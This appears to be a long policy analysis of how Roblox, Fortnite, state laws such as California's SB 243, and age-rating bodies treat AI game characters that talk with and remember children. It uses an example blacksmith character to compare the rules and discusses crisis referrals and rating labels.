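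Roblox's later wording partly settles that question, since it refers to continuous conversation with "chatbot-like" features, and a game master working behind the scenes doesn't sound like one. But a long adventure makes little sense if the game master forgets last week's betrayal, and under the memory rule, remembering it could make the game adults-only. A study tool that recalls a pupil's trouble with fractions could be restricted in the same way, although few people would call it a companion.

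The usual reply is that such tools can save progress without saving conversation. The study tool could store a score for each topic, and the adventure could store the king's opinion of the player as a number. This would keep much of the benefit, but developers would have to trust that Roblox won't count the numbers as saved context. GUARD's exclusion for narrow purposes would be more lenient towards a maths tutor, provided the tutor couldn't talk about anything else.

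Under the rule, a child could also talk for six hours to a character that forgets each visit, and the game would keep its lower label as long as its main purpose was something else. Supporters might answer that each visit at least starts afresh. That helps if the danger comes from a relationship that continues for weeks, but not if a single long conversation can cause harm.

Finally, a ban in well-supervised games may push minors towards apps with weaker protections. A 15-year-old who wants to be remembered can look for a companion app that asks only for a birth date, where she would lose Roblox's filters and crisis referrals. None of the rules described here comes with a measurement of how many minors would do this. The same objection applies to any age limit, but it is stronger against a single platform's policy than against a law, because Roblox can restrict only its own games, while New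 York's law and the GUARD Act would also apply to companion apps. Even a law would be hard to enforce against a model that a teenager downloads and runs on her own computer.

Roblox still lets children talk to characters that forget, which makes its rule easier to defend than a ban on all AI conversation. How many minors the rule keeps out depends on how accurate the age checks are and whether developers answer the questionnaire honestly. One developer who replied to the 2025 announcement doubted that Roblox would enforce the rule, saying that many inappropriate games still carried the label for all ages.

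## The view that a character may talk with minors if it keeps to the game

Roblox's age limit depends largely on memory. In 2025, California instead exempted game characters from its companion chatbot law if they can talk only about the game. Oregon and Washington have since passed similar exemptions. Epic Games has a looser rule in Fortnite, which bans AI characters from certain roles, such as romantic partner, but doesn't limit them to talking about the game.

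### The argument for limiting the subject

People who hold this view think a character becomes dangerous when a child starts to confide in it. They see a blacksmith character that can discuss only iron, swords and the road to the mine as a talking toy. If it can also discuss a girl's dog and her quarrels with her mother, they think it becomes something like a friend, but without a friend's judgment. If it stays off those subjects, they think it matters much less that it remembers what she ordered.

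A narrow subject also makes filtering easier. The filter for an open-ended character has to recognise everything harmful the character might say, including things nobody thought of in advance. A village blacksmith's filter can instead block whatever isn't about the village. If a player asks him about dieting, the filter can block his answer without checking whether the advice is dangerous.

The game also keeps most of its appeal under this limit. KRAFTON's playtesters warmed to Ella when she remembered which rifle they wanted, a detail that concerns only the game.

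### California's exemption, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs. The definition mentions two ways of meeting them: having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions".

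The blacksmith has a name, a trade and a gruff voice, so he has human-like features. It is less clear whether he can sustain a relationship, because the law doesn't define "multiple interactions", which could mean visits on different days or several exchanges in one afternoon. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the State Assembly, the trade group TechNet raised this problem before the vote, asking whether any model that can draw on earlier queries would count.

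The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether it meets the definition. A studio therefore can't avoid the definition by arguing that it built a blacksmith character to sell swords.

The game exemption has four parts, and each leaves some room for argument.

The bot must be "a feature of a video game". A blacksmith in a village where players can do many other things clearly qualifies. An AI friend may not qualify if the game consists only of talking to it, since the bot is then the whole game.

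The character must be "limited to replies related to the video game". A blacksmith could tell a player "Your sword is ready", but probably couldn't say "A good dog is hard to lose" unless the line was about a dog in the game.

To qualify for the exemption, a character must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, even when the subject belongs to the story. In Where Winds Meet, the player has to lead the guard Zhao Dali from despair to determination. That conversation is plausibly about mental health, so he could fall outside the exemption even when he behaves as his designers intended.

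Finally, it must be unable to "maintain a dialogue" on other subjects unrelated to the game. The word "maintain" suggests that lawmakers were worried about long conversations and might tolerate a stray remark. But the requirement that replies relate to the game makes no exception for stray remarks. A lenient reading would let the blacksmith say he was sorry about the dog before returning to the sword, but a strict one would not.

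### What the law requires without the exemption

In California, a game with a companion chatbot can still be open to minors, but the chatbot's operator has a set of duties. An operator is anyone who makes the chatbot platform available to a user in the state. On Roblox or Fortnite, that could include both the platform company and the person who built the game.

Some duties apply whatever the player's age. If a reasonable person would take the character for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. Players are more likely to make this mistake with a voice in a shooter than with a cartoon blacksmith. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit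 some minors.

If the operator knows that a player is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to an AI. It must remind her of this and suggest a break at least every three hours while the interaction continues. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling her to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

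A large studio could meet these duties without much trouble. If it accepted them so that its blacksmith could talk about the dog, the girl would get the reminders and, in an emergency, the referral. The law requires neither if the blacksmith is exempt.

### How the exemption entered the bill

Late amendments on September 4, 2025, exempted video games and smart speakers and weakened several other provisions. The bill lost some support as a result, according to the Assembly analysis.

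The Tech Oversight Project was one group that left. In a letter quoted in the analysis, the group objected to exempting video games, "where AI chatbots are already interacting problematically with kids". It also objected to weaker protections for minors, the loss of independent audits, and the delay in reporting until 2027. Common Sense Media also opposed the final bill, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which attributes the child safety groups' opposition to "industry-friendly exemptions". TechNet, by contrast, opposed the bill because it argued that even the amended definition covered too much.

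Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that October and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred minors from using companion chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Newsom warned that this could unintentionally lead to a total ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The test for the game exemption he signed is worded even more strictly, because "cannot discuss" lacks the word "foreseeably". But a game character that fails this test only subjects its operator to some duties, and is not put off limits to minors as it would have been under AB 1064.

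On September 10, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed a set of child safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A studio that relies on the game exemption would need to check whether each newer law has a similar exemption.

### New York, Oregon and Washington

New York's first companion law, S-3008C, from 2025, is separate from the law on minors that Governor Hochul signed in October 2026. The 2025 law's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start unsolicited exchanges, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Operators must disclose that the companion is an AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours, whatever the user's age. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address self-harm.

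California and New York could therefore treat the same blacksmith in opposite ways. If he comforts the girl and forgets her when she logs off, he loses California's exemption but is further from New York's definition of a companion. If he talks only about swords but remembers her and asks how her last one held up, he could be exempt in California but closer to New York's definition.

Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The laws cover systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including by retaining a user's preferences across sessions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Both laws generally exclude narrowly tailored video game features.

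An exempt game also doesn't have to provide the protections these laws added to California's model. Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, and Washington requires hourly reminders for them, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington also restricts chatbots' requests for purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship going, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. Suppose the blacksmith tells the girl that they can't stay friends unless she buys him a silver hammer. Limiting him to talk about the game wouldn't prevent this request, and Washington's restriction might not apply to him.

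A studio that sells its game across the United States has to consider more than these four states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had companion chatbot laws by the middle of the year.

### Fortnite's rules for talking characters

Epic released Conversations, its tool for AI characters, in April 2026. At first, developers could experiment with it but couldn't publish the results. They have been able to publish them since July 30, according to Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes*.

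Rule 1.22 of Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) bars developers from creating a persona "designed to provide medical or mental health guidance" or one that plays a date, a romantic partner or "other intimate companion". It also bars them from trying to get around Epic's safety systems, for example by designing a persona to evade the content restrictions. Penalties go up to an account ban. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) lists no change to the rule after April, so these limits presumably still applied when publishing opened.

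A separate rule bars developers from requesting or collecting personal information anywhere on an island. A developer who instructed a blacksmith character to ask the girl which school she attends would break it, even if the character forgot her answer immediately.

The first two limits in rule 1.22 apply to the role a developer gives a character, whereas California's exemption applies to what the character is able to say. A Fortnite blacksmith could console the girl about her dog if the developer hadn't designed him as a counsellor. The phrase "intimate companion" might cover a character designed to be a child's best friend, but the words around it suggest that Epic meant a romantic one.

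Epic relies partly on characters having short memories. Its April announcement describes characters that remember what has happened "in the game session", and the resets between rounds keep that memory short. Developers may be able to get around this limit, because they can change a character's prompt while the game runs and their code can receive data from its replies. If an island saves some of that data between visits, as games save scores, the developer could put it back into the prompt next time. Saving that a player ordered a sword looks compatible with Epic's rules, but saving that her dog has died looks like gathering personal information.

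Epic has also locked the personalities of 17 well-known Fortnite characters, including Peely, so developers cannot rewrite them as confidants for children.

The company's analytics and payouts, however, give developers a reason to build characters that children keep talking to. Developers can see what share of their players talked to a character and how many times, on average, those players talked to it. Eligible developers also earn payouts based on engagement with their islands. Rule 1.22 doesn't limit how long children talk to a character.

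### What "cannot" means for a language model

The persona prompt and the filters can usually keep the blacksmith talking about the game, but they can't guarantee it.

Suppose 100,000 children play each day, 2% of them raise something outside the game, and the controls turn the conversation back 99% of the time. Even with that excellent success rate, 20 children a day would have a conversation the blacksmith is supposed to be unable to have, so a literal reading of "cannot discuss" would disqualify him.

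The literal reading also has a problem, because the only characters sure to pass are those with prewritten lines, and most of them hardly needed an exemption since they never gave "adaptive, human-like responses". A court might therefore accept a character whose maker had taken strong, well-tested measures. The law firm Fenwick takes a similar view of liability in general in its advice to studios, *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026). It expects the legal question to become whether the studio built reasonable safeguards, though it warns that "the model said it" is generally no defence.

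If a studio relies on the lenient reading and that reading turns out to be wrong, it will have been running a companion chatbot with no published protocol and no reminders for minors. It would be safer to keep the blacksmith to the game and still carry out the duties that apply to companion chatbots.

A character would come close to passing the literal test if the model interpreted what the player says and then chose from, say, 2,000 lines that writers had prepared. The blacksmith would understand a question in any wording, and a reviewer could read everything he might answer. But he would lose much of the improvisation that made the studio want a language model.

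### What the game may remember

California's exemption doesn't mention memory. It limits the blacksmith's replies and leaves open what the game saves from the girl's side of the conversation.

If she tells him about her dog and he answers that he only knows iron, the game could still save what she said, as with Ella. The next week he might say, "The kennel has a new pup. Five hundred coins." The game would then be using her grief to sell her something, even though his line is about the game and mentions no forbidden subject.

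The omission is odd because some of the bill's supporters thought memory was part of the danger. The Transparency Coalition told lawmakers that companion chatbots typically retain context over several sessions, which gives users the illusion that the chatbot knows them. It also said that users tend to form strong bonds with these chatbots. If the coalition is right, limiting what a character may discuss deals with only part of the problem.

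Defenders of the exemption can answer that rules about storage belong in privacy law. But lawmakers could also close the gap by limiting the exemption further, to characters whose games save nothing about the player except game events.

### When a child mentions self-harm

The conflict is sharpest if the girl tells the blacksmith that she wants to hurt herself. If he urges her to get help, he has arguably discussed self-harm, and the studio may lose the exemption. He could keep within the exemption by asking what else she needs from the forge, but he would be ignoring the child.

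Other rules for games conflict with this view. Roblox requires AI characters to encourage a player in crisis to seek support, and KRAFTON's safety statement for Ella includes a similar commitment. Epic's Fortnite characters direct players who express thoughts of self-harm to professional help. A studio that takes California's exemption too literally could break Roblox's policy.

A fixed referral, which a person writes in advance and the game displays itself, would resolve most of this. It could work as follows:

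1. A filter checks the girl's words before they reach the model.
2. If it detects a possible reference to self-harm, the game withholds her words from the model and pauses the conversation.
3. The game shows a short message in plain language, outside the story. It asks her to tell an adult she trusts and gives a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States.
4. When she returns to the forge, the blacksmith greets her with a prewritten line and the game continues.

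The wording of SB 243 gives this design some support. Its reporting rules treat the operator's "crisis service provider referral notification" separately from a chatbot's "response" about suicidal thoughts, and the operator's protocols are supposed to prohibit only the response. That suggests lawmakers didn't regard a notice from the operator as the chatbot discussing the subject. The rules apply to companion chatbots, so they don't settle what an exempt character may do, but it would be strange for the act to penalise a game for showing a notice that it requires for companion chatbots.

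There is also a good reason not to have the character give the answer. The Assembly analysis describes a 14-year-old in Florida who told a companion chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character that he thought about suicide. The chatbot told him not to talk that way, but it stayed in character and said it would die if it lost him. He later took his own life. This was a companion app rather than a game, and one case can't show what caused a death. But it does show that a model can stay in a role when a child needs it to stop.

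Fortnite's tools offer a partial way to build the referral. A developer can describe a condition, such as the player asking for the time, and have the model trigger the island's code when it judges that the condition is met. That code could display a fixed message. But the same model would then both detect the crisis and reply to it, so a separate filter is safer.

Detection remains difficult in either case, because players talk about dying all the time. Suppose that in one day 10 children mean it and 1,000 players say something similar about the game, such as "I'll just kill myself and respawn." A filter that catches 90% of the serious remarks and wrongly flags 5% of the others would show 59 messages, of which 9 would reach a child who needed one. An unnecessary message takes up a few seconds of a player's time, so a studio can tolerate many false alarms. It should worry more about the child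 the filter missed, and about children who see the message so often that they stop reading it.

Another difficulty, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, is that an operator may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health to detect a crisis. A game can limit this by checking each remark as it arrives and saving only a count of the crisis messages it shows. California requires operators to report such a count each year and forbids them to include personal information about users.

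Legislators could remove the remaining doubt by stating that a game never loses its exemption for making a crisis referral. Until they do, the fixed message is the best option for a studio that wants the exemption. A studio that still has doubts should show the message and accept the duties.

### What the blacksmith could say

The table applies these rules to the ten-year-old girl. The replies are invented, and the California columns assume that a court would accept well-tested controls.

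| What the girl does | Likely to keep California's exemption | Likely to lose it | On a Fortnite island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where to find iron | "Try the north shaft, but mind the water." | — | The same reply |
| Says her dog has died | "That's one to tell someone at home. Your sword will be ready at dusk." | "Tell me about him. What do you miss most?" | He may console her, if the developer hasn't designed him as a counsellor |
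| Asks him to be her best friend | "A smith is always glad of a good customer." | "Always. You can tell me anything." | Unclear, because the ban on an "intimate companion" may cover only romance |
| Says she wants to hurt herself | The game pauses him and shows a fixed referral | He talks it over with her | He directs her to professional help |
| Comes back a week later | He may mention the sword, whatever else the game has saved | "How is it at home without your dog?" | He has forgotten her, unless the island saved something |

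Some parents will find the exempt blacksmith's answer about the dog cold. A ten-year-old who has just lost a pet might feel brushed off, and a sentence of sympathy is unlikely to make him her confidant. That kind of relationship starts when he invites her to tell him more. A better exemption would let him say once that he is sorry and suggest that she talk to someone at home.

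## The view that age ratings should deal with it

An age rating is the minimum age that a rating body or platform assigns to a game. Rating systems grew out of worries about sex and violence, and some now also cover spending and online chat. On this view, ratings should also take into account characters that remember players. Studios could build these characters, and parents would find out about them before buying the game.

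The German games industry association, game, recommends Germany's age rating system as a model for Europe in *Stellungnahme zum Hearing 2 der Unabhängigen Expertenkommission* (game, 2026). The submission deals with features such as purchases and chat between players, so applying its argument to AI characters is an extension.

### How a game gets its rating

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the industry's non-profit self-regulatory body, rates games in North America. ESRB's *Ratings Process* describes the steps for a boxed game. The publisher fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant content, and sends a video of typical play that includes the most extreme content. The publisher must also disclose any relevant material that players can't normally reach.

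At least three trained raters review the video. They recommend an age category, content descriptors (short labels for what led to the rating) and interactive elements (labels for features such as in-game purchases). A publisher who dislikes the result can change the game and submit it again. After release, testers may play the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything. According to ESRB, ratings are voluntary, but all console makers require them.

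Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) rates games for most of Europe. Staff at NICAM in the Netherlands and the Games Rating Authority in the UK play the games before issuing a rating, according to the June minutes published as Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026). Germany has its own body, the Unterhaltungssoftware Selbstkontrolle (USK), where a representative of the German states issues the rating, according to its guiding criteria (USK, 2022).

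These methods are too slow for app stores. ESRB assigned just under 1,300 ratings in 2002 and almost 320,000 over twelve months two decades later, according to Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride*. To cope with the volume, rating bodies from several countries launched the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013. A developer answers one multiple-choice questionnaire, and software converts the answers into a separate rating for each region. ESRB's president, Patricia Vance, told the US trade association ESA that IARC had issued more than 20 million certificates.

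IARC doesn't require a video, although rating bodies can test a game later and correct its rating. If a small studio sold the blacksmith's game only as a download, its developers might be the only people to assess him before release.

### Lines that don't exist at release

All these procedures work best when the content exists before the game goes on sale, because the publisher can then find the worst scene and film it. But the blacksmith's worst line may not exist until a player says something nobody at the studio thought of.

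Memory also creates a practical problem, because a rater who plays the game once will never see the blacksmith recall an earlier visit. If she quit and came back, she would see how he behaves on the second visit but not the thirtieth. Vance says that ESRB needs to see what led to an extreme moment and what happened just after it, since the reason for an act often matters as much as the act. With the blacksmith, three weeks of conversation with one child could have led to that moment.

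The best-known precedent for content that raters didn't see dates from 2005. A hacker found half-finished code on the disc of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that enabled an interactive sex scene, which became known as "Hot Coffee". ESRB changed the game's rating from Mature (17 and over) to Adults Only (18 and over), and shops pulled it from their shelves. ESRB then threatened to fine publishers $1 million if they failed to disclose content that would affect a rating. As of 2022, it had never imposed that fine, according to Axios.

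The Hot Coffee case suggests that a rating body will act even on content that ordinary players can't reach. The blacksmith's studio would have a weaker excuse, since a player might get a terrible reply just by talking to him. But the Hot Coffee publisher could have listed the content, because the code was on the disc from the start. A studio can't list replies that its model hasn't generated yet.

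The studio can still disclose what it knows, including the persona prompt, the filters and the worst replies from its own tests. If its testers had got the blacksmith to describe torture and the studio didn't disclose it, the case would resemble Hot Coffee. The studio would be harder to blame if a player found a new trick a month after release. Either way, the ESRB could raise the rating.

### Whether a feature should raise the age

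ESRB and its European counterparts disagree about features other than content, such as purchases and chat. The football game EA Sports FC 26 has no objectionable content, but it sells random items. ESRB rated it E (for everyone), and PEGI rated it 3. USK has raised its rating for the series to 12, mainly because of the games' purchases and rewards for regular play, according to TechSpot.

ESRB bases its age ratings on content and its context, and labels features separately. In *Europe's game rating agency takes aim at in-app purchases, loot boxes*, an ESRB spokesperson told PC Gamer that parents want to know about chat and spending, but that letting such features change the age category could confuse them. ESRB therefore leaves the decision to parents and recommends parental controls. When ESA asked Vance how ESRB ensures that games are safe for younger players, she answered that it doesn't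 do that and that its job is to inform parents.

A supporter of ESRB's approach can argue that a 16 rating on a football game might make parents think it is violent. Critics can reply that many parents won't read the smaller labels, and that parental controls that block games by age rating won't account for the feature unless it changes the rating. A setting that blocks messages from other players wouldn't necessarily stop an AI character from talking.

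PEGI took the opposite view in 2026. Games submitted since June 1 have had to meet its new criteria, which are set out in a presentation (PEGI, 2026). The table gives the main thresholds, with reasons from the Better Internet for Kids minutes.

| Feature | Lowest PEGI rating | Reason or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 | Mainly to inform parents |
| Loss of content or status for not returning | 12 | Works like a punishment, which younger children don't understand |
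| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12 | Puts pressure on younger children to pay |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16 | Players pay for an outcome that depends on chance |
| Communication with no muting, blocking, moderation or reporting | 18 | Sets a minimum standard that most companies already meet |

PEGI set the threshold for random items even though academics had told it there was no hard evidence of harm. It could presumably take the same precautionary approach to characters that remember children. PEGI also planned to start reclassifying some existing games on October 1, so games already on sale could be affected too.

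Since January 2023, USK has been able to give a game a higher age rating because of its features, but it judges each game individually and considers the publisher's precautions. According to game, the German games industry association, about 30% of the games USK examined had potential risks of this kind, and about a third of those got a higher rating. For the rest, the publisher's precautions were enough to avoid one.

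USK's practice is based on the legal idea of "personal integrity", which is broader than any of PEGI's categories. In USK's criteria, it includes a child's privacy, inner autonomy and management of relationships. A feature counts only if it is a lasting part of the game and causes a lasting disturbance, so a character that only annoys or briefly upsets a child doesn't meet the test.

### Who asks about AI characters

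Valve, which runs the PC store Steam, asks developers the most direct question about generated dialogue among the rules cited here. The question, as quoted by GosuGamers, begins "Does this game use generative artificial intelligence to generate content". It covers both content made in advance and content "live-generated" during play, so a developer would have to answer yes for the blacksmith.

Valve's *Content Survey* requires the developer to describe the guardrails that stop the AI from generating illegal content. That is a low standard for a game aimed at children, because a reply can be unsuitable for a ten-year-old without breaking any law. Valve also refuses to sell games that generate adults-only sexual content live, but it doesn't ask developers what a character remembers.

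Apple's "Dating and Relationships" category, which carries an 18+ rating, covers some AI characters. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* applies it to a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion" that draws the user into sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated". A blacksmith character who flirts with the player would qualify, but one who only remembers the player's dead dog would not, because none of Apple's categories is about memory. Apple has also told developers to count the output of "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they report how often sensitive content appears, according to 9to5Mac.

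The rating bodies' published labels and criteria are less specific. ESRB says its interactive elements cover location sharing, purchases, interaction between users and unrestricted internet access. PEGI's new categories don't include AI characters. Google Play uses IARC's questionnaire for games, and Google's *Content rating requirements for apps, games, and the ads served on both* doesn't mention AI characters or their memory, even in its short descriptions of the Australian and South Korean ratings, though those countries' full criteria may go further.

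Version 11 of the IARC questionnaire might ask about AI. PEGI's presentation says this version is gradually bringing the new criteria to participating stores, but doesn't give the wording of the questions. Roblox's own questionnaire does ask developers whether a game has cross-session memory or open-ended AI conversation.

A rating body can act on what an AI character says without asking a specific question about AI. The law firm Härting warns developers that AI behaviour unsuitable for minors can lead to a higher USK rating than they intended. If a blacksmith character swears at players, a rating body can treat it as swearing, whether a person or an AI wrote the line. Rating him is harder if every line is harmless and parents object only to how much he remembers.

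### Whether "I missed you" is a reward

PEGI's new categories might still cover some remembering characters. The answers below are inferences from its wording, and PEGI may decide differently.

Suppose the blacksmith says "I missed you" when the girl returns. PEGI's category for returning players lists daily quests and login streaks as examples, which both make it worth coming back on a particular day. A greeting she would hear whenever she came back doesn't do that, so it probably isn't a reward in PEGI's sense. If he gave her a silver nail for each consecutive day she visited, the game would need at least a 7. PEGI's director, Dirk Bosmans, has said there is no reason to give Animal Crossing, a game with such incentives, a very high rating, so PEGI seems to consider a 7 enough for friendly encouragement.

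If a ten-year-old's friendship level with a blacksmith character fell whenever she missed a day, she would lose a status she had already earned, and PEGI would rate the game 12. But the blacksmith could instead say, "I sat by the forge all evening and you never came." She would lose nothing that the game counts, so PEGI's wording doesn't seem to cover the line. Yet it might put more pressure on her than losing a few friendship points, and it is closer to the punishment that PEGI says younger children don't understand.

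The same category could discourage studios from deleting children's data. If the game deleted the blacksmith's memories of the girl because she had stayed away, she might lose her place as an old friend, which looks like a penalty for not returning. PEGI's minutes refer to players who don't return daily, so deletion after a month away would probably not count as one. It would help if PEGI confirmed this, so that studios don't keep children's conversations to get a lower rating.

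Talking to an AI game character probably doesn't count as communication for age ratings, because the relevant rules seem to be about people. ESRB's "Users Interact" label is about communicating with others online, and Apple defines messaging as users communicating with one another. PEGI says the "Safe online gameplay" article in its code of conduct requires companies to prohibit certain conduct by players.

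Even if PEGI counted conversation with AI characters as communication, only games with no restrictions on it would get an 18 rating. A game with an AI blacksmith could avoid that rating by including a chat filter and a button for reporting him. The rule might therefore catch the most careless studios, but it wouldn't take into account whether a character remembers players.

### The blacksmith's rating

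Suppose the blacksmith's game has mild, cartoonish fighting and, with scripted dialogue, would get E10+ from ESRB, 7 from PEGI and 6 from USK. E10+ means the content is generally suitable for ages 10 and up. The table shows estimates of how the rating would change as the studio adds features, assuming testers find no unsuitable replies.

| What the studio adds | ESRB | PEGI | USK |
|---|---|---|---|
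| Unscripted replies, forgotten after each visit | E10+ | 7 | 6 |
| Memory of the iron and the sword | E10+ | 7 | 6 |
| Memory of the dog and her dislike of school | E10+ | 7 | 6, or 12 if USK sees a risk to personal integrity |
| A gift for each daily visit | E10+ | 7, with a descriptor | 6, or 12 if the pressure is strong |
| Friendship that falls after a missed day | E10+ | 12 | Possibly 12 |
| A silver hammer for real money, with a countdown | E10+, with an "In-Game Purchases" label | 12 | Possibly 12, depending on precautions |

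Under ESRB's approach, none of these features changes the age rating, and only the hammer adds a label. PEGI would raise the age rating for a countdown on a hammer, but not for a character who asks a grieving child about her dog. On Apple's App Store, the swords alone could get the game a 13+ rating, because Apple gives that rating to games that frequently feature weapons and lists swords as an example.

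USK has the most room to respond to the personal memories. According to its criteria, children aged 6 to 11 are still learning to tell a game from reality, and the youngest of them can be harmed by elements that repeatedly make them doubt that the game is fiction. A blacksmith character who asks about the player's real dog might do that. USK could therefore justify a 12 rating without a new rule, but it would first have to find that the effect was lasting.

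On Roblox, the version that remembers the dog would be adults-only. According to the June minutes, the platform was about to adopt IARC, so PEGI ratings would appear on individual Roblox games. A parent could then see a PEGI 7 rating on a game that Roblox bars under-18s from playing.

### Worst reply, safeguards or a new label

A rating body that wanted to do better could rate the blacksmith by the worst reply testers get from him. This is closest to the ESRB's current practice, and parents would understand it. But the result would depend heavily on how thoroughly they tested. If one reply in 100,000 deserved an adults-only rating, a studio that sampled 1,000 replies would have about a 1% chance of seeing one, and a studio that sampled 100,000 about a 63% chance. The more careful studio would be more likely to get the adults-only rating for an identical character.

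The rating body could remove that incentive by fixing the number of tests or running them itself. It would also have to decide how much effort testers can fairly put into tricking the model. If they may spend a week on it, almost every game with unscripted dialogue could end up rated 18.

A ratings board could instead rate the safeguards. USK already gives credit for word filters, blocking and spending limits when it rates chat and purchases. There is also a precedent for content that doesn't exist at release. According to Google's descriptions of the ratings, USK can give its lowest rating to a social network if all user material is thoroughly reviewed, filtered or moderated. *USK Reviews and Changes Age Ratings of Roblox* (Kleffmann, 2025) reports that when USK reviewed almost 20 platforms for user-made games, half kept their ratings and the rest got higher ones, including Roblox, which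 went up to 16.

If age ratings take safeguards into account, studios have a reason to improve them. But a questionnaire can establish only that a filter exists, not that it works. Studios may also forgo a lower rating if the safeguard costs them money. USK was willing to give lower ratings to games in which spending was off by default, but only one game in two years qualified. Studios might be just as reluctant to turn off a character's memory if it brings players back.

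The third option is a new descriptor for AI characters. ESRB says it has added labels before, including one in 2020 for purchases with random items. PEGI already has a "parental guidance recommended" icon for apps whose content nobody can classify beforehand, but it created the icon for services such as streaming portals. If the blacksmith's game carried that icon, parents would know that something in it might be unsuitable, but not what.

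A more useful label would need only a few factual questions in the developer's questionnaire:

1. Can any character give replies that nobody wrote in advance?
2. Can any character use information from a player's earlier visits?
3. If so, does that information include anything the player said, or only game events?
4. Is this memory off until someone turns it on?

The answers could lead to labels such as "AI Conversation" and "AI Character Remembers Conversations". The blacksmith character that remembers only the iron would get the first label, and the one that remembers the dog would get both. This would give studios a reason to choose the safer kind of memory, which Roblox's rule doesn't do. A rating body could verify most of the answers from the game's design, without predicting what the model will say.

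A label doesn't keep anyone out of the game, and it may not change what studios do. PC Gamer's reporter noted that ESRB's purchase label, introduced in 2018, doesn't seem to have done much to slow the spread of in-game purchases. But parents can't act on a feature they don't know about, and ESRB could add the label without giving up its view that features shouldn't change the age rating. PEGI and USK could use the same answers to raise the age rating, and lower it again if memory is off by default.

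### Objections to relying on ratings

In a chapter of *Aufwachsen mit KI* (Weßel and von Gross, 2026), the media-law researcher Stephan Dreyer argues that the main problem with companion apps is the relationship, including emotional dependence, rather than any single statement. If the same is true of game characters, a rating system built to find the worst scene will miss a child's dependence on a blacksmith who is kind in every line. USK's attention to relationships partly addresses this. But Dreyer points out that Germany's law on youth protection in online media also refers to personal integrity, and that no regulator has yet ruled on whether it covers simulated relationships.

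A game also gets a single rating, but a character with memory treats each child differently. A lonely ten-year-old and her cheerful classmate may have very different conversations with the same character. USK's principles partly allow for this by requiring raters to consider vulnerable children as well as average ones, though not extreme cases.

An AI blacksmith may change after its game is rated. The ESRB regularly retests online games that receive continual updates, and publishers must resubmit a game if an update changes content relevant to the rating. A studio might not consider a replacement language model new content, since the forge, the swords and the persona prompt stay the same. Rating bodies could require studios to report a change of model or memory system.

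A rating body's rules apply only where stores use its ratings. Apple has its own system, and Steam lets publishers decide whether to show a PEGI rating. The June minutes record a worry that developers are moving to Steam because it has fewer rules. If PEGI raised the age rating for games whose characters remember conversations, a studio could sell its game on Steam without showing the higher rating.

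## The view that memory should be allowed under design rules

Some people think games should be allowed to have characters that remember children, as long as rules govern how the characters behave. They worry more about how a character uses its memories than about what it remembers. For example, a blacksmith who remembers a girl's dog could mention it to comfort her for a moment or to make her feel guilty about logging off. Supporters of this view would ban only the second use.

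### The argument for regulating behaviour

Memory is a large part of the appeal of these characters. *Reshaping the Game*, Belitz and Hembt's legal guide for studios, describes "living" characters as the flagship use of autonomous AI in games. Such a character remembers whether the player helped or betrayed him, and the story changes accordingly. The case for memory is even stronger for a study tool that recalls a pupil's trouble with fractions.

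Supporters also doubt that age limits keep children away from AI. In his chapter for Weßel and von Gross, Dreyer reports that 91% of 12- to 19-year-olds in Germany use AI tools, up 29 percentage points from a year earlier. He expects minors to keep using the big chatbots because methods of estimating age are unreliable, and he warns that those who are turned away may move to less regulated ones. Most of this use is for schoolwork, so the figures are evidence that teenagers can easily reach a language model, but not that many want game characters that remember them.

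A rule about behaviour can also be more precise than a rule about a feature. Belitz and Hembt describe software that detects when a player is getting frustrated and makes the enemies weaker. The same software could offer the player something to buy at that moment. Banning frustration detection would prevent both uses, but banning only the timed offer would preserve the helpful one. Supporters think rules on memory should likewise restrict its harmful uses rather than ban it altogether.

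The German agency for the protection of minors in the media, BzKJ, has published one of the fuller lists of such rules. In June 2026 it held an online round table with about 20 experts and representatives of OpenAI, Snap and Microsoft. BzKJ's *#ZUKUNFTSWERKSTATT* (2026), which summarises the discussion, starts from children's rights to protection, empowerment and participation, and proposes safe default settings for chatbots and AI companions. The three companies would have to follow such rules, so their participation may have made the proposals easier for industry to accept.

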